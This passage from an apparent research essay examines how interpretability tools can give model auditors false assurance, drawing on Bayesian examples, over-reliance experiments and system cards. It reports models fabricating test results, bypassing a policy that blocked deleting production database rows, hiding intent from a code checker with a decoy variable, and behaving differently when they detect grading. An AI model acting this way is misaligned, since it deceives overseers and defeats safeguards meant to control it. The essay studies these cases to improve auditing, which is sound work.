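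Comparing only the real output with the transcripts would give the tool's uplift, but the scrambled output helps to explain it. If $A_R$, $A_S$ and $A_T$ are accuracy with the real output, the scrambled output and the transcripts alone, then

$$A_R - A_T = (A_R - A_S) + (A_S - A_T).$$

The first term on the right measures how much it matters that the output belongs to the model under audit. The second measures the effect of having irrelevant output from the same tool. Here is an example with invented figures:

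| Condition | Correct verdicts | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts alone | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| With real output | 66% | 80% | 14 points |
| With scrambled output | 52% | 79% | 27 points |

The tool provides 6 points of uplift in this example, so it would look successful in a simple comparison. But auditors are almost as confident with the wrong output as with the real one, although the wrong output lowers their accuracy by 8 points. Even with the real output, their confidence rises more than their accuracy. A developer who saw these results should keep the tool but give little weight to how confident auditors feel after using it.

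Researchers would need to warn auditors that some output might be unreliable, both for ethical reasons and because auditors would object to being fooled. The warning would probably make them more careful than usual, so the experiment could understate how much they rely on bad output in a real audit.

The number of auditors needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 75%, a conventional test needs about 150 verdicts per condition, assuming the verdicts are independent. That would take 38 auditors and, at half an hour per model, about 230 hours of their time. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65%, which is closer to what the better tools added for AI agents in *Pando*, would take nearly 1,500 verdicts per condition and more than 360 auditors, probably more than the field could provide. A first trial could therefore detect a large benefit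 or a large harm, but finding "no significant difference" would not rule out the small benefit that current tools seem most likely to provide. Real auditors would also spend much longer than half an hour on a model, and a tool that takes days to learn might look worse in such a trial than it is.

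## How could an interpretability display produce false assurance?

An interpretability display can produce false assurance even if everything on it is accurate, because it is easy to conclude more from it than it supports. This could happen in at least four ways:

- The auditor takes the absence of a warning as evidence that there is no problem.
- The auditor counts output that repeats the transcript as new evidence.
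- The auditor takes a description of what the model represented internally as the reason for what it did.
- People who read the auditor's report see the conclusion without the caveats.

Any one of these mistakes could produce false assurance, and they can also compound. Nobody has tested for them in model auditors, so the evidence comes from arithmetic, experiments on other groups and AI agents, and Anthropic's published audits.

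### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem. The auditor runs a tool that catches 40% of such problems and raises a false alarm on 10% of models without one. (All of these figures are invented.) If the tool raises no alarm, the probability of a hidden problem becomes

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 0.069,$$

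or 6.9%. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a problem, and the tool would miss 60 of them. It would also give a clean result for 810 of the other 900, so 60 of its 870 clean results would be wrong.

The clean result has therefore reduced the risk by less than a third. Two fairly ordinary mistakes make the reduction look much larger:

| How the auditor interprets the clean result | Estimated probability of a hidden problem |
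|---|---|
| Correctly | 6.9% |
| Counts it twice | 4.7% |
| Believes the tool catches 90% of problems | 1.2% |
| Makes both mistakes | 0.1% |

An auditor who reports 1.2% understates the risk by a factor of almost six, even though the tool worked as designed. An alarm from the same tool would be much more informative, raising the probability to 31%, because 40 of the 130 alarms in 1,000 cases would be genuine.

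Auditors could easily overestimate how much a tool catches, because published detection rates come from test models. *The Model Organism Lottery* showed that these rates depend heavily on how researchers trained those models. The AI agents in CHIVE also tended to treat a tool's failure to find anything as stronger evidence than it was. But the experts in the sandbagging game distrusted their probes, so auditors won't necessarily accept a clean result, at least when the output is hard to interpret.

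A detection rate also applies only where someone has used the tool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, assesses whether its own alignment assessment is reliable. Anthropic examines the model's internals for this because a clever enough model could fool the behavioral tests. An AI investigator used a natural-language autoencoder to look for places where the model's internal state differed from its words, but it reviewed only transcripts that Anthropic's behavioral monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

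That is a sensible way to investigate known oddities with limited time. But this search would not have covered a problem that a model hid so well that its transcripts looked normal. A reader who treats the section as an independent check on the behavioral tests is assuming that Anthropic ran a search the section doesn't describe.

### Evidence that isn't new

Counting a result twice may sound careless, but it can happen without anyone noticing. An auditor might look at a clean display, then read an AI-written summary of the same display and become more confident. In the example, the odds of a problem start at 1 to 9, and a clean result multiplies them by 0.60/0.90, or two-thirds. Counting it twice gives

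$$\frac{1}{9} \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \frac{4}{81},$$

which is a probability of 4.7%. Running a second, equally good tool would justify that figure only if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Two tools that read the same activations may well miss the same things.

Repeated mentions of a concept within one tool's output can also give false assurance. *White-Box Interpretability* summarizes the methods in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, including a tool that describes activations in words. According to this summary, the tool may confabulate, but Anthropic treats consistent mentions of a concept at several positions as solid evidence. Consistency helps rule out random errors but is less useful against systematic ones, because the same tool produced every description and neighboring tokens share most of their context. If the tool misreads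 a passage at one token, it could easily misread it at the next.

The most important overlap is probably between the problems the tool catches and those visible in the transcripts. Suppose half of the problems in the tool's published test were visible in the transcripts, and the tool caught 70% of those and 10% of the rest, for an overall rate of 40%. An auditor who has read the transcripts carefully and found nothing should use the 10% rate, because a visible problem would already have turned up. The tool also flags 10% of harmless models, so for this auditor a clean result is equally likely with or without a problem. If the auditor put the chance of a problem at 10% after reading the transcripts, it should still be 10% after a clean result, not the 6.9% that the 40% rate would imply.

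This is an extreme case, but CHIVE's results suggest that the overlap can be large for simple behaviors, since the tools there mostly showed the agents what they could already see. It is a mistake to treat such output as independent confirmation.

### What Anthropic's system cards claim

Three of the system cards that Anthropic published in 2026 show what claims based on internals look like in practice. They are the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June. These are some of the claims:

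| Model | Claim based on internals | Alarming or reassuring | What the model visibly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It is "aware that these actions are transgressive" | Alarming | Took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal |
| Opus 5 | "the grader likely won't care" | Alarming | Planned to mention a double-counted receipt, but didn't |
| Opus 5 | Internal references to "self-preservation" are not concerning in themselves | Reassuring | Wrote notes for its own future sessions |
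| Mythos 5.1 | It "never actually ran it in the session" | Alarming | Reported test runs although it had no tool for running code |

None of these passages compares the finding with what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone. The AI investigator read the transcripts alongside the autoencoder's output, so the published findings don't show how much came from each. In the case of the test runs, a careful reader could have spotted the fabrication, because the model had no way to run anything. The autoencoder's output adds the claim that the model knew it was inventing the result. Deliberate fabrication is more worrying than a mistake, but a reader might have guessed from the transcript that it was deliberate. Anthropic could check what the autoencoder contributes by giving the same investigator the same transcripts without the autoencoder's output and counting how many of the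 findings the investigator still reached.

In the "grader" example, Opus 5 was auditing expenses, and its instructions didn't mention grading. It noticed that two overlapping rules would count one receipt twice, and wrote in its visible reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the autoencoder's descriptions included the phrase about the grader and another suggesting that the grader might be lenient. The final answer gave the double-counted total without the note. Someone reading only the transcript could have noticed the missing note, but would have had little reason to connect it with a grader.

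### What a model represents and why it acts

Opus 5 may have left out the note because it expected a lenient grader, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the same descriptions appear when the model includes such a note. If they are just as common then, they don't explain the omission. A researcher could test this explanation by suppressing the representation of a grader, or by changing the prompt to make clear that someone will check every overlap, then seeing whether the note comes back.

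Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind for the June card. Steering against grader awareness affected how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments. An intervention like this is much better evidence of a cause than a description of the model's internal state is.

A model may contain information that it doesn't act on. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in a clinical setting that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazard information inside a model and the model's output behavior. An auditor who saw only the internal result could have concluded that the model would handle hazards well. The same gap is a reason for caution about alarming readouts, because a model could represent deception, perhaps as something to avoid, without deceiving anyone.

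A claim about causes can also make bad behavior look better. In another case, Opus 5 tried to delete rows from a production database, and a policy blocked it. It considered handing the operation back to the user, but used a workaround without asking. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model believed the user had already approved the deletion. The user had not, and the model never offered this belief as an excuse. If the belief caused the action, the model was mistaken rather than defiant, and a developer might fix the problem by making it check for approval. But if the model would have used the workaround without that belief, the fix would fail, and the auditor would have wrongly excused the behavior.

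Anthropic didn't consider the self-preservation references concerning in themselves, noting that they were consistently in a descriptive, third-person style and didn't express a first-person desire to survive. However, if the verbalizer used on Opus 5 also learned to write by imitating another model's summaries, the third-person style may come partly from the tool. The notes may well be harmless, since leaving useful information for a later session is ordinary in a long task, but the style of the description is weak evidence that they are.

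In September, Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it had found in Mythos 5.1 were "indicators of significant misalignment concerns", and noted that they were consistent with earlier models. The comparison is some evidence that the new model isn't unusually bad. But if the tool missed the same problem in every model, the results would look equally consistent.

### How the caveats get lost

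The activations in the September analysis came from an early snapshot of the model, saved before training ended. Anthropic states this clearly in the section on internals, but the list of key findings, 35 pages earlier, includes the white-box results without this caveat. The chapter also opens with a note that evaluations used the final model unless otherwise specified, so someone who read only the key findings would reasonably assume that these results were about the released model.

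The missing caveat could matter because training after the snapshot might have removed a problem or introduced one. Suppose that a third of hidden problems appear only after the snapshot. A tool that catches 40% of the problems present at the time would then catch about 27% of those in the released model. With the same false-alarm rate, the chance of a hidden problem after a clean result would be 8.3% instead of 6.9%. The difference is modest in this example, but readers who don't know about the snapshot can't adjust for it.

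The layout of the key findings could mislead readers in another way. One line says that Mythos 5.1 showed few signs of sandbagging. This result came from what Anthropic calls a "lightweight black-box audit", in which a grader model rated 800 transcripts, 500 of them from a version of the model without safeguards. Because the line appears directly under the white-box results, a reader might assume that Anthropic had looked for sandbagging inside the model.

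Anthropic had tried to catch such problems by asking an instance of Claude Mythos 5, with access to many internal discussions, to check a near-final draft for material misrepresentations and omissions. In its published review, the model called the draft accurate and candid and raised some reservations about what it left out, but did not mention either of these points. They are small flaws in an unusually detailed document, and readers can find them because Anthropic was willing to publish the details.

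Each shorter version of a finding leaves less room to explain its limits. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had "experimented with interpretability methods" as practical tools. By June, the executive summary included the claim that Mythos 5 is aware of its transgressions, in a single clause with no error rate. Politicians and journalists may read only that summary, and people who expect an audit to guarantee safety are likely to take it as more certain than the auditors intended. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) listed false confidence and "safety washing" among the risks of auditing AI.

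### When people would rather not know

The points so far apply to auditors who want to know what is wrong and make honest mistakes. A large experiment on loans suggests that incentives can also affect whether people look for problems. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, online participants acted as loan officers for a real lender. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) gives the number of participants as 2,512. They decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower's chance of default at less than 10% and the other's at more than 90%.

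Participants could choose whether to see the AI's predictions and whether to see an explanation of them. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, some received a fixed $0.50 bonus and others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Chan (2025) registered both choices as the main outcomes in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* before the experiment began, so there is little risk that he picked them after seeing the results.

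*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants looked at the AI's predictions, but only about 45% looked at an explanation when they had the option. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to seek the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, which could reveal that the AI had penalized borrowers for their race or gender.

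Chan interprets this as willful ignorance, since the explanation could have made a profitable decision uncomfortable. People who did learn that the AI had penalized non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override it. When the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared, so the participants with a stake in repayment were probably not just saving time.

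An auditor who hopes for more work from a developer has a similar reason to accept a reassuring headline score without opening the output behind it. Staff auditors may feel the same pressure, since Apollo Research notes that they could be lenient to avoid seeming to slow down their colleagues. But the comparison is loose, because the participants were not auditors and nobody had hired them to look for faults. Professional auditors have a duty to look and may damage their reputation if they don't. An effect of about nine points, with bonuses of a dollar or less, also gives little idea of what would happen with a large contract at stake.

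More than half of the participants who could see an explanation chose not to. This simpler result may apply better to auditors, so a statement that they "had access to" interpretability tools is poor evidence that they studied the output.

People can also skip an explanation because they don't realize how useful it would be. In a second experiment, an AI had labeled a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether that gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the time earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason for the label, they could now discount the label. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. When someone explained this reasoning to them, it rose by 23.7%.

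A model auditor who learns something that the developer's interpretability tools don't take into account could stop investigating too early. For example, an auditor who discovers that the training data contained fictional conversations about deception has more reason to check what a deception probe is responding to, but may feel that the discovery has already answered that question. False assurance can therefore come from using interpretability tools too little as well as from trusting them too much.

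### The case for an imperfect signal

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argues that an imperfect tool is still worth having if it provides some signal and its errors differ from those of other methods. He once thought interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but now sees it as one layer of defense among several. He also thinks people who argue for relying on interpretability often hold black-box tests to a stricter standard and overlook equally fundamental problems with interpretability.

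Apollo Research similarly argues for combining methods with uncorrelated errors, and points out that an audit can reduce risk without finding every flaw. Konrad and colleagues also value evidence about a model's internals, but they oppose making it the deciding condition for deployment.

This argument has become stronger as transcripts have become less trustworthy. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, its activations might reveal the problem when reading more test transcripts may not.

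In one test, for example, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking with a user who had become dependent on it. It handled the conversation well and kept encouraging the user to turn to friends, family and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the autoencoder's output described the conversation at several points as a scored exercise. The possibility of a roleplay or test appeared in the model's visible reasoning only much later, and briefly. The finding is a good reason to check whether the model would treat a real user worse, though it doesn't show that it would.

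This kind of hidden awareness may be common in training. Digital Applied (2026), analyzing the June card, reports that about 24% of training episodes in certain coding environments contained signs that the model knew it was being graded, though it almost never mentioned this in its text. The awareness apparently affected how the model presented its work, but not the code itself.

Some alarms are less independent of the transcript than they seem. *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning*, by akulakov, retells a case from the Mythos Preview card in which the model used macros in a task that apparently ruled them out. The model then added a variable called No_macro_used, set it to "True", and never used it. Anthropic's tool described this as a trick to obscure intent from a program that checks code. The model's written reasoning didn't mention this intent, and akulakov concludes that the deception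 left no visible record, but the variable was visible in the script, and a suspicious reviewer could have asked what it was for. The tool drew attention to the variable and suggested a motive, which is still useful when there are thousands of scripts to review.

Nanda's argument is compatible with the argument about false assurance. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out, and thinks that failing to find misalignment is only weak evidence of its absence. Similarly, an alarm from the invented tool at the start of this section triples the probability of a problem, while a clean result barely lowers it. An alarm also gives the auditor something specific to investigate by other means, such as changing the prompt, so a false alarm can be corrected.

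The two arguments differ mainly in their assumptions about how independent the tools are. Suppose reading transcripts catches half of all hidden problems. If the tool catches 40% of the problems that readers miss, the two methods together catch 70%. If it catches only 10% of them, the total is 55%, and if its false-alarm rate is also 10%, its alarms on those missed problems are no better than random. A developer could estimate the tool's detection rate for missed problems by planting problems in test models, setting aside the ones that transcript readers find, and reporting what share of the rest the tool detects.

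## Which working methods reduce over-reliance?

Writing down a judgment before opening the tool is the method with the most evidence. It made lay people less likely to copy an AI's mistakes, and accountants who did something similar were better at finding errors. But it didn't help doctors in the most recent experiment, and it can leave people attached to a wrong first view.

Researchers have tested two of the methods below on financial auditors: estimating a figure before seeing the client's, and short written prompts called nudges. The evidence on checks that take little effort comes from lay people, and the evidence on second readers from radiologists. The control outputs in the worked example at the end are proposals that nobody appears to have tested on auditors of any kind.

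### The expectation comes before the comparison

Auditing standards already contain a version of deciding first. When an accountant tests an account by analysis instead of checking individual invoices, the accountant develops an expectation of the amount, decides how large a difference would need explaining, and then compares the expectation with the recorded figure. For example, a hotel with 100 rooms, 70% occupancy and an average price of $120 should earn about

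$$100 \times 365 \times 0.70 \times \$120 \approx \$3.07 \text{ million}$$

a year. If the auditor has decided that a difference of more than $150,000 needs explaining, recorded revenue of $3.6 million calls for an investigation. An auditor who set the limit after seeing the $3.6 million could easily decide that half a million dollars was normal variation.

This procedure still allows an auditor to look at the client's figure before forming the expectation. But in the gross-profit experiment by Pike and colleagues, auditors who formed the expectation first were much more likely to find the true cause of the misstatement.

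Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose extending the rule to AI. The accountant would record an independent estimate, see the AI's output with links to its sources, verify it, and then write a conclusion that explains which advice the accountant accepted or rejected. They haven't tested whether this improves judgments. They warn that such checks can become a formality, and that accountants can anchor on a mistaken first estimate.

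### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing, or designing a task so that people have to think before they accept a machine's answer. The 199 lay participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, some had to wait 30 seconds, and some had to click a button to see the suggestion.

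These are the shares of answers that named the right ingredient:

| Help from the AI | All questions | AI wrong | AI right (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Suggestion and explanation with forcing | 57% | 27% | 67% |

The last column follows from the other two because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Forcing more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions. It also seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. An auditor looking for faults might accept that tradeoff.

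The forcing results combine all three designs, which didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing improved the full decision, including the choice of replacement, mainly among participants who enjoy demanding thinking.

Experts may respond differently. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start, and eight recorded their own diagnoses first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second group 65%, a borderline difference (one-sided p = 0.07). Deciding first made the radiologists agree with the AI less, whether it was right or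 wrong. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but those who decided first found the AI less useful.

They also hardly ever changed their minds. They revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, and only about 5% of those where the AI had disagreed with them. That was probably too few. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. This group's final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was 4 percentage points more accurate (94% versus 90%). If $a$ is the share of findings on which only the AI was right and $h$ the share on which only the radiologist was right, then

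$$a + h = 11\%, \qquad a - h = 4\%,$$

so $a$ is 7.5%. The AI was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, at least according to the majority view of an earlier panel of radiologists. Deciding first gave these experts some protection from the AI's errors, but they also made little use of its better answers.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found the opposite problem. Forty-eight physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

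On the last ten recordings, the final answers of participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer were 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of those who decided first had not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, so these participants were abandoning correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Only 12.5% of all participants reported noticing the decline before the researchers asked about it directly.

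The experiment is good evidence that an independent first answer isn't enough to prevent over-reliance if people don't stand by it. It doesn't establish that deciding first is harmful, because each group had 24 people, and in the last block the researchers had also deliberately paired each sound with a picture from a different recording.

Confidence may explain part of the difference between the two groups of experts. The veterinary radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, whereas almost half of the heart-sound participants had no professional experience. The heart-sound participants became less confident in their first answers as the AI got worse, although their accuracy had not fallen. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated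 with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were correct.

Model auditors using an unfamiliar tool may be more like the medical students than the radiologists. They should probably write down both their first verdict and their reasons for it, so that they can compare the tool's output with those reasons and not just with a feeling of confidence. Keeping a running count of how often later checks confirm the tool's output would also make it easier to notice if the tool becomes less reliable. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior, distinct from trust, so a team that wants to measure it should count how often auditors change their verdicts after seeing the tool's output instead of asking how much they trust the tool.

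### Questions to ask during a review

Some prompts make people examine an AI's output more closely, but it is hard to predict which. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

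People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often (p = 0.008). But the assumptions group didn't do significantly better than the group with no prompt, so the evidence that looking for assumptions reduces over-reliance is weak. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, which is a reason not to choose an audit checklist by asking people which one they like.

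*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) reports that checking an AI's work step by step can reduce over-reliance, but that people who make a mistake at one step may then rely on the AI too little.

### Two nudges for junior auditors

A nudge steers people by slightly changing how they encounter a choice, without removing any options. *Enhancing auditors’ professional skepticism through nudges* tested two nudges on auditors with at most a year of experience. The social-norm nudge was a message that people the participant's age do very well on audits because they pay attention to detail and notice aggressive reporting, meaning accounting that makes a company look better than the rules allow. The justification nudge was a message asking participants to imagine defending their opinion to superiors and possibly regulators, and stating that some auditors had recently received sanctions for missing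 aggressive reporting.

In an online experiment, 100 auditors in France reviewed 14 pieces of evidence about a fictional company, three of which indicated aggressive reporting. They then rated the company's overall reporting from 1 (not aggressive) to 10 (very aggressive). The average rating was 6.43 with no nudge, 6.50 with the social norm nudge, 6.20 with the justification nudge, and 7.19 with both. Only the combination differed significantly from no nudge, and the overall test across the four groups was borderline (p = 0.07). The case had no correct score, so a higher rating isn't necessarily better.

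The second experiment had a better measure. Twenty auditors in Canada each reviewed four companies while an eye tracker followed their gaze, then picked out the items they considered aggressive. The auditors found an average of 1.4 of the three planted items with a nudge and 0.93 without (one-tailed p = 0.04). They also looked at the evidence more often and returned to items sooner with nudges, which the researchers interpret as closer attention.

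Everyone first reviewed the company without a nudge, so practice could explain both the improvement and the change in eye movements. The score also counted only the planted items that people found, so someone who flagged more of everything would have scored higher.

An audit team can try these nudges with little effort or expense. But a warning about sanctions for missed problems pushes people only toward reporting problems. A version for model auditors could require a written justification for clearing a model as well as for reporting a problem with it.

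### When checking is cheap

Explanations usually fail to reduce over-reliance, but Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a case in which explanations did reduce it. Across five studies, 731 lay participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually set to be right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

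The highlighted route reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, but made no detectable difference on small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help even on the largest mazes, because following them took a lot of effort. When the researchers colored the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody in a group of 15 followed the AI's wrong answers. People also checked more when a correct answer earned them $0.50 instead of $0.01.

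Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. A simple version of this argument gives a rule for audits. Suppose a tool's claim is wrong with probability $p$, a check catches a wrong claim with probability $q$, and a wrong claim in the final report costs $L$ hours to put right. Checking saves time on average if its cost $c$ satisfies

$$c < pqL.$$

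If one claim in ten is wrong, a check catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each missed mistake wastes 50 hours, then it is worth spending up to four hours checking each claim. An auditor who has to do the checking but doesn't lose the time when a mistake is missed will tend to check less than this.

A person can prove that a highlighted route through a maze is right by following it to the exit without crossing a wall. Most interpretability output can't be checked this way. For example, reading an autoencoder's description more carefully can't prove that the description is true, however clearly the tool presents it.

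An auditor can often check a claim about why a model did something with little effort, by rerunning the model with the suspected cause removed. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed two parameters in a script, the model's mistake went from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. The test needed no access to the model's internals. A few dozen runs are enough to detect a large effect. About 25 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 60% to 20%, but a fall from 10% to 5% would take more than 400. The check also takes more effort when each run is a long task that touches outside systems.

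### A second reader who hasn't seen the tool

Breast screening programs typically have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and have a procedure for settling disagreements. A model audit team could do the same by giving the transcripts to a second person who doesn't know what the tool or the first auditor concluded.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied non-blind second readings, in which four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women with the first reader's marks on the screen. The first reader was sometimes a person and sometimes an AI. When each breast in each second reading is counted separately, the radiologists removed 193 of 394 false alarms but caught only 20 of 52 missed cancers. The difference between those rates could be due to chance, but a missed cancer is plausibly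 harder to correct because there is no mark to reconsider.

Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI, and in 13.6% when they didn't (p = 0.029). They were also more likely to overturn the AI's errors than a colleague's. No second readers worked without seeing the first reading, so the study can't show whether that would have worked better. It does suggest that second auditors should know where the tool's output came from when they look at it.

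### Working through one finding

The following case and all its figures are invented. A model summarizes weekly safety inspections for a plant manager in at most 80 words. One report lists nine passed checks and a failed pressure valve, and the model leaves out the valve in 30 of 50 runs. A natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mention "keeping the manager happy". The auditor has to decide whether to report that the model hides bad news to please its reader.

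The auditor should have written down a prediction before opening the tool. They might have put the chance of deliberate concealment at 35% and named the word limit as the main alternative explanation. They should also have written what they expected the tool to show if the model was concealing something, such as more references to the manager in the runs that omit the valve than in the runs that include it.

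Meanwhile, a colleague reads only the transcripts and writes down the likely causes. Suppose the colleague also suspects the word limit, and lists a wish to please the manager as a less likely cause. The colleague thought of that explanation without the tool, so the report shouldn't claim that only the tool could have revealed it.

Next come the control outputs, which show what the tool produces when the claim is false or irrelevant. They are useful because people can respond to output that carries little information. Rosbach and colleagues, for instance, found that an AI's estimates influenced pathologists regardless of how accurate the system was. The simplest control here is the 20 runs in which the model did mention the valve. Suppose the phrase about the manager appears in 23 of the 30 runs that omit the valve and in 15 of the 20 that include it. The likelihood ratio is

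$$\frac{23/30}{15/20} \approx 1.02,$$

so the phrase is almost equally common either way and tells the auditor very little about which runs will leave out the valve.

A scrambled control tests both the tool and the person reading its output. The team mixes sets of genuine descriptions with scrambled sets, taken from other summarizing tasks, and asks someone to look for signs of concealment without knowing which sets are which. If this person finds signs in six of ten genuine sets and five of ten scrambled ones, the impression of concealment probably doesn't come from anything specific to this case.

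Another control is to apply the same method to an untrained model, which has the same structure but random weights. This works best for probes. If a deception probe trained on the untrained model scores as well as one trained on the real model, both are probably picking up the wording of the texts rather than a concept the real model has learned. For a natural-language autoencoder, the team would have to train a new one on the untrained model, which would rarely be worth the effort for a single finding. Nonsense from the existing autoencoder would show only that its input was unfamiliar.

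None of these controls rules out the manager as a cause. The model could represent the manager's wishes in every run, and those wishes could make an omission more likely in all of them. To test that, the auditor has to intervene, in this case by changing the prompt and running each new version 50 times:

| Prompt | Summaries that left out the valve |
|---|---|
| Original | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| No mention of the manager | 28 of 50 (56%) |
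| Limit raised to 200 words | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Both changes | 5 of 50 (10%) |

The word limit clearly matters. Mentioning the manager has an estimated effect of 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so a moderate effect is still possible. The model may also write as if a manager will read the summary even when the prompt doesn't mention one. A stronger test would replace the manager with a safety inspector who wants to hear about every failure. Another, if the auditor has white-box access, would suppress the relevant features.

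The last step is to record what would have changed the conclusion. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a format for decisions in work with AI agents, with five parts that also fit an audit finding:

- Options: the model hides bad news to please the manager, or it drops details to meet the word limit.
- Recommendation: report that the model omits safety failures under a tight word limit, and don't report deliberate concealment.
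- Rationale: omissions fell by 48 points with a longer limit, and the tool's references to the manager were about as common in complete summaries.
- Confidence: 90% that the limit is a major cause, and 70% that the manager has little or no effect.
- Falsifier: a fall of at least 30 points after removing the manager, with the word limit unchanged, would have supported concealment.

Auditors should write down the falsifier before the reruns, because once they have seen the results, they can easily choose a test the results already pass. Lumbroso also suggests testing such a record by asking a second reader to use it to predict behavior under a new change. Here, the reader might predict more omissions with a 50-word limit, and the team could run that version to check. Lumbroso gives examples of the format in use but no controlled test of it.

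The finding is still serious, because a manager who relies on these summaries could miss a dangerous valve. But the likely remedy is to allow longer summaries or add an instruction to list failures first. A report of deliberate concealment could have led the developer to look for a motive instead.

A team can't do all of this for every result. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision, and an audit team could reserve the full procedure for findings that would change its verdict. That would leave out most clean results, where there is no suspected cause to remove. For those, a second person could read a random sample of the transcripts in full, without being told that the tool had found nothing.

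## Which institutions of financial auditing could protect model audits?

Good documentation and outside inspection are probably the easiest safeguards to borrow from financial auditing. Independence is at least as important, but hard to achieve while AI companies choose their own auditors and lend them the tools. Second reviews and graded opinions could also help, although reviews have a mixed record in accounting. These safeguards all work less well without an agreed standard for auditors to apply, and there is no agreed standard for what makes a model sound.

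The evidence on how well these institutions work comes from financial auditors, their regulators and one experiment on pollution auditors. None of it measures how the institutions would affect model audits.

### Who pays the auditor

Financial auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, but those companies pay their fees. Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for audit work in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. Congress responded by restricting the services that auditors can sell to audit clients and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors, but clients still pay for their own audits.

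Brundage and colleagues argue that making the fee independent of the result isn't enough, because auditors may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favorable findings. They want auditors to move toward payment from other sources.

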